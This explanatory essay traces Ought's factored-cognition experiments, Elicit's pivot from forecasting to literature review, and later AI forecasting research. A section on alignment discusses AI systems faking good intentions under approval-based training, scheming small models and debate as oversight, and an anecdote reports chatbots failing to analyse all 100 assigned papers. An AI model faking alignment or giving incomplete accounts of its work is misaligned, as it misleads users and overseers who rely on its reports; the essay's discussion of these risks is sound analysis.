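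Later in 2022 Ought released the *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial on writing programs that break up a question and pass the pieces to a language model. Ought released the tutorial with the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), free software that records every call to the model so that a developer can find the step where an answer went wrong.

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, applied these tools to questions that mattered to Elicit's users. They started from Elicit's existing method, in which one model picks the most relevant paragraph of a paper and another answers from it. They ran this method on papers for which they had correct answers, used ICE to find the step that failed, broke that step down further or otherwise improved it, and repeated the process. The scores below are for papers held back for testing.

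| Task | Elicit's method | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
| Identify the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% |
| Identify the groups in each experiment | 55% | 86% |
| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These gains are large, but some of the tests were small. The placebo descriptions came from only 20 trials, so the improvement there was from 5 correct answers to 13.

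The reasons for the gains are less favorable to factored cognition. The team wrote two sets of steps for deciding whether a trial used a placebo. The first followed their own reasoning: list the groups in the trial, describe each, ask whether any looks like a placebo group, and ask whether participants could tell which group they were in. The second asked whether each paragraph indicated a placebo, then combined the answers. Almost all of the improvement came from the second set. A crude program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, close to the full system's 98%, though it scored only 10% on describing the placebo.

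In the task about adherence to treatment, most of the original method's errors were reports that a paper didn't mention the subject when it did. In all 51 of these cases, the method had picked the wrong paragraph. When given the right paragraphs, it scored 77%, higher than the final version's 70%. Adding steps didn't always help, since the score on this task fell from 61% to 54% when the team added one to remove unneeded paragraphs. Reppert and colleagues acknowledged that their decompositions mostly helped by letting the model make better use of a long text. This is useful, but it is far from breaking a hard argument into steps that a person with little context can judge.

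The developer supervised the 2023 programs and always had the correct answer to compare with, whereas Ought's judges in 2019 did not. The programs also mainly produced answers, which was a return to factored generation. Ought still used the technique after changing course, but the programs did not rerun the 2019 games with models in place of people or settle the question behind those games.

Other evidence on process supervision was better, at least in mathematics. OpenAI found that a model trained to score each step of a solution was much more reliable than one trained to score final answers. It said nobody knew how far this result would extend beyond mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether a step is correct.

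### Whether a product could serve alignment

In the 2022 question session, software developer Yonatan Cale asked why Ought's work wouldn't "kill us all", since an AI that can plan its way through vague, complicated problems is exactly what many people fear. Stuhlmüller answered that the danger came from systems trained end to end on human approval, because such training can't distinguish a system with the right intentions from one faking them. He said Ought would instead combine smaller models, each checked by people for its own job, an approach he called "interpretability-by-construction". He didn't expect to avoid end-to-end training entirely, but thought reducing it would help.

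Cale worried that the parts might be misaligned, and that a collection of well-behaved parts might still pursue something its users hadn't meant, and do so very effectively. Stuhlmüller replied that a small model is less likely to be scheming without anyone noticing, and that narrow tasks are easier to specify and test. For example, Elicit might break "Was this a double-blind study?" into whether the participants and the researchers were blinded, and eventually into whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo. It is hard to see what a model could gain by scheming about that last question, and its answer is easy to check.

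This deals with the first worry much better than the second. Reppert and colleagues cited an estimate by Press and colleagues that language models get about 40% of composite questions wrong even after answering every subquestion correctly. Errors in combining answers aren't the same as misalignment, but they show that checking each part isn't enough to establish that the whole is right. Ought tried some small models, but its own system relied on text-davinci-002, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI, for much of the work.

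Cale also pointed out that Elicit only gives advice, and asked whether that was supposed to make it safe. Stuhlmüller said no, because for a sufficiently advanced AI there isn't much difference between giving advice and acting.

Ought chose to build a product when most alignment researchers were writing papers. Stuhlmüller explained that Ought's approach depends on reasoning steps that people endorse, which is hard to study without people who have real problems and care about reasoning well. Planning a product also helped Ought choose tasks, which had been difficult before. Someone else at Ought hoped Elicit would show that a safer method could compete, so that others would adopt it out of self-interest.

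Stuhlmüller acknowledged that nobody may learn anything about alignment from building what users need most, and that the best way to improve a product may be to plug in a bigger model. He worried about reaching for the "decomposition hammer" too often. He also suspected that Ought would find it harder to make good choices as a for-profit company. In September 2023 Elicit became a separate company, a public benefit corporation with $9 million from investors. That removed a protection Stuhlmüller had thought worth having, though it doesn't prove the choices got worse.

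### Later tests of checking in parts

Other researchers took up the question that Ought had stopped testing on people. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) describes an experiment similar to Ought's games. People answered hard multiple-choice questions with limited time to look at the passage, and some also read arguments and counter-arguments about the answers. The counter-arguments didn't make them more accurate. An earlier study with a single round of arguments had found a similar result. Stuhlmüller later wondered how much these failures came from giving the judge so little context, and how much from design details that could be changed. He had been unable to answer the same question about Ought's own experiments.

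*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a recent study, tests the idea with language models on code and logic problems. A second model looks for a flaw in an answer and steers the dispute towards one part of it, so the judge has less to check. The researchers described earlier evidence on debate as mixed. Debate looks best when the debaters can show the judge evidence that would otherwise be hidden, and studies in which the judge can see everything have often found little or no effect. The researchers did not use plain accuracy as their measure, because judges who hear only from the model defending an answer become more likely to accept that answer. One reader on LessWrong described the results as mildly positive.

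This method suits code and logic, because a single faulty step can show that a whole proof fails. Many of the false claims that Ought's film-review judges accepted had no such step, because the problem was missing evidence.

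## Whether forecasting was the right place to start

Elicit was mainly a forecasting tool for less than a year. Ought had a working version by July 2020. By December, Ought was testing GPT-3 features for what Byun, posting as jungofthewon, called "the earlier steps" in a forecaster's workflow. A user gave a few examples of an "action", and Elicit applied it to thousands of publications or datasets. Byun listed four kinds of action: searching for think-tank publications, searching for datasets, searching for related questions on forecasting sites, and splitting up a vague query. None helped users express a probability, which had been Elicit's main purpose until then.

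### From forecasts to papers

Byun explained the change in the 2024 interview with Latent Space. After a few months of work on the forecasting tool, Ought realised that the research behind interesting predictions about important events was much more of an obstacle for people than expressing the probabilities.

Ought had said much the same in its August 2022 question session. Someone writing a software library for forecasting data asked why Ought had abandoned Ergo, its Python library for combining judgmental forecasts with statistical models. Ought replied that for many questions the bottleneck was the research and reasoning that go into a good forecast, rather than forecasting infrastructure.

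Both explanations came after the fact, but the December 2020 features fit them. Ought had already called research "the most time consuming part of the forecasting workflow" in its October 2020 post, where it also wrote that language models could help by finding datasets and base rates (how often similar things have happened before). It seems to have learned only over the next few months that research mattered more than the rest of the tool.

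Ought (2020) wrote in its forum announcement that Elicit was already helping forecasters, so Byun's recollection that Ought decided to build a product at the start of 2021 can't be literally right. The announcement was written at the time, which makes it better evidence than a memory more than three years old, and Byun said in the same interview that the first Elicit was a forecasting assistant. Ought probably committed to a general research assistant in early 2021. In 2022 Ought wrote that it had spent the past year building Elicit for reviews of empirical literature, which puts that narrower focus in 2021.

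In between, Ought spent several months working out what a research assistant should do. Staff worked alongside researchers and tried out ways to find experts or come up with good research questions. Elicit's landing page gave almost no information, but people signed up anyway, and Ought used a form to ask them why. The overwhelming answer, in every field, was that they wanted help with literature review. The team thought this sounded too hard and held off for a while. Stuhlmüller then built a first version in a weekend. A user could ask how creatine affects cognition and get back a list of claims, many of them irrelevant. The team posted printouts of bad results on the wall to shame itself into improving. By August 2022, more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, and about 10,000 used it each month.

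### A wrong market or a useful probe

There is a good case that forecasting was the wrong first market. According to Byun, Ought had considered literature review first but passed it over because it expected many others to build tools for it. When Ought came back to the idea, hardly anyone had. Ought found demand for such tools as soon as it asked people an open-ended question, which it could have done in early 2020.

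Watching forecasters showed Ought only that research was hard. It learned from the sign-up form which part of research people wanted help with. This counts against the kinder interpretation, that forecasting was a useful way to study where people get stuck because a forecaster has to commit to a number and defend it.

On balance, forecasting looks like a mistake, though one that lost Ought little time. Ought corrected it within months and could not have built much of a literature tool before GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 anyway. Literature review also offered faster feedback, an advantage the founders' accounts don't mention. Anyone can open a paper and check in minutes whether a trial used a placebo, whereas a forecast may take years to score. Ought had chosen forecasting partly because this slow feedback made it a hard test for machine learning.

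### Elicit as a company

After its 2023 spin-off from Ought, Elicit passed $1 million in annual recurring revenue within four months of launching, according to Latent Space. At that point it mostly searched for papers, summarised them and extracted data from them.

By 2026 Elicit had rebuilt itself around research agents, as its founders explained in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Radically Better Reasoning*. An agent writes a plan in a small programming language that Elicit designed, for example "screen all these papers, then extract data from them", and the software runs the plan as written. Elicit works with seven of the top 20 life sciences companies, on tasks such as ranking drug targets and defending a drug's price to regulators.

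Byun mainly claimed that Elicit applies the same process to document 9,999 as to document 5, and that no other model can guarantee this. Stuhlmüller described an informal test in which the team asked several agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a cancer drug. When asked afterwards how many they had analysed, general-purpose chatbots replied that they hadn't done all 100. Running a fixed plan prevents this failure, but any step can still produce a wrong answer. Stuhlmüller also mentioned that Anthropic had recently launched a workflow feature with similar properties.

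### Language models against human forecasters

Others later built what Ought had described in 2020. An early landmark was *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), in which Halawi and colleagues gave a language model access to news articles and trained it on selected examples of reasoning. The model came close to the combined forecast of a human crowd. Forecasting systems have improved a lot since then.

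The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on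 ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions usually need more judgement than the benchmark's others, which are generated from data series such as share prices.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* pointed out that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which do better. The institute had acknowledged that the baseline was old and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

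Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, tested this across the whole benchmark and found that none of its 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten the price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. This weakens the benchmark as evidence of independent judgement, for the human result as much as for the AI one.

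Tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoid the problem of the old baseline. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answer the same new questions as the bots, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. In spring 2026 the Pros and bots shared 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros won.

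| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Individual Pros still have a small lead. In spring 2026 nine of the ten beat every individual bot, and in the summer four did. Even so, forecasters who had doubted the machines were changing their minds. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), he judged that they were close, though by then he was working with an AI forecasting company. On questions that resolve within months, the best systems are now about as good as the best people.

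### Training on questions that have already resolved

Most of the best forecasting systems use existing models rather than ones trained from scratch to forecast. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual design as a frontier model inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process. Cassi's system generates subquestions and search queries, then retrieves and filters recent information. Several models make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and chooses the final number.

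Researchers have also found a way to train models on outcomes, which Ought thought would be too slow for long-term forecasts. They use questions whose answers are already known, hide the answers from the model, and reward it according to its Brier score. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, with a reward of −(p − y)², where p is the model's probability and y is the outcome.

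This reward makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a model believes that an event has probability q. The penalty it can expect for reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q. A model that assigns a 70% probability and reports it has an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 90% instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.25.

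Chandak, Goel and colleagues used the approach on a much larger scale in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), with about 50,000 questions generated from news articles. They found that the Brier score alone barely rewarded a model for guessing on hard questions, and got better results by also rewarding correct answers.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do the research as well. The model forecast 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, each on several dates before it resolved, searching only for articles available by each date. All the events came after the model's release, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. Training improved its Brier score on new questions from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version of the score adds up the errors for every possible answer, so the numbers are higher than ForecastBench's.) It still did worse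 than the market's forecasts.

The experiment also bears on Ought's belief that research was the bottleneck, because Ye and colleagues separated finding evidence from turning it into probabilities. The untrained model scored 0.801 without articles (lower is better) and 0.702 with articles it found itself. The trained model scored 0.642 with those same articles and 0.628 with the better ones it found itself. So having some research helped most (0.099), but interpreting it better helped much more (0.060) than finding better articles (0.014). The bottleneck may be different for Ought's users, who were people, but the result suggests that Ought could have gained more than it expected by continuing to work on the probabilities.

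Replaying old questions removes the wait for an answer, but it creates other problems. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a model may have seen the outcome in its original training data, and that a reward based on one outcome can teach it to rationalise what happened. If an unlikely event occurs, a model that foolishly called it certain gets full marks. Training on many questions averages out these undeserved rewards.

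*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaked answers by using live questions and waiting for them to resolve. Its model improved over eight days of training. But training must again wait for outcomes, so this only works for events in the near future.

Questions about past events can't easily replace long-term ones either. Ye and colleagues needed events from after their model's release, which limited them to about seven months of forecasts. To practise 20-year forecasts this way, a developer would need enough text from more than 20 years ago to train a capable model on that text alone. The feedback problem that worried Ought can therefore be avoided for short-term questions but still applies to long-term ones.

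### Whether splitting up questions helps

Ought had expected machines to need a method such as factored cognition to outperform people. Systems now match top forecasters, mainly because of stronger models, better research and averaging. Many of them also generate subquestions, so decomposition may have helped somewhat.

The most direct test comes from the forecasting company FutureSearch. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions that would resolve by the end of 2025. For each one, an agent wrote three to five subquestions, which GPT-5 researched and forecast. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast from this material and the original research. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

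That is a modest gain, and decomposition may not explain all of it. The researchers looked into the subquestions two days after the main questions, so some of the improvement could have come from newer information. The version with subquestions also did more research. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, that version did better 94.4% of the time, which is suggestive but short of the usual 95% standard even for a one-sided test.

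A survey of people who had built bots for the spring tournament gives weaker support. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* reports that bots that researched subquestions did slightly better (a correlation of 0.24 across 41 bots), but a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance. None of the 33 features in the survey was significantly correlated with performance after Metaculus corrected for testing so many.

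These systems use decomposition differently than Ought's experiments did. The model that makes the final forecast sees the whole question and all the research, so the subquestions are a way of gathering more evidence.

### Distant and conditional questions

AI forecasting has been tested almost entirely on questions that resolve within months. Ought also hoped to help organisations that plan decades ahead, but there is little evidence of how well even people forecast that far out. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on which superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The long-term questions will not resolve for years.

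Skill at short-range forecasting also may not carry over to longer horizons. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested 28 models on forecasts of whole distributions at increasingly distant horizons. More capable models did better at the nearest horizon (a correlation of 0.67) but worse at the farthest (−0.42). The stronger models extended a trend upwards more confidently, so their forecasts were further off when the trend broke. The interval around the −0.42 correlation runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so the reversal could be slight.

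AI systems also struggle with conditional questions, such as the October 2020 post's example of a company deciding whether to advertise. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discussed the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems had improved but were still behind superforecasters. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts.

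Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell the company what to do. If the company usually advertises when it expects strong sales, revenue will be higher in months with advertising whether or not the adverts work. The company needs a causal forecast of how much revenue the adverts would add. Causal forecasts are hard to score in the real world because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on a strategy game, *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again.

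Alexander writes that forecasters of every kind do unusually badly on AI progress, the subject of Cotra's report. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI had solved one by November.
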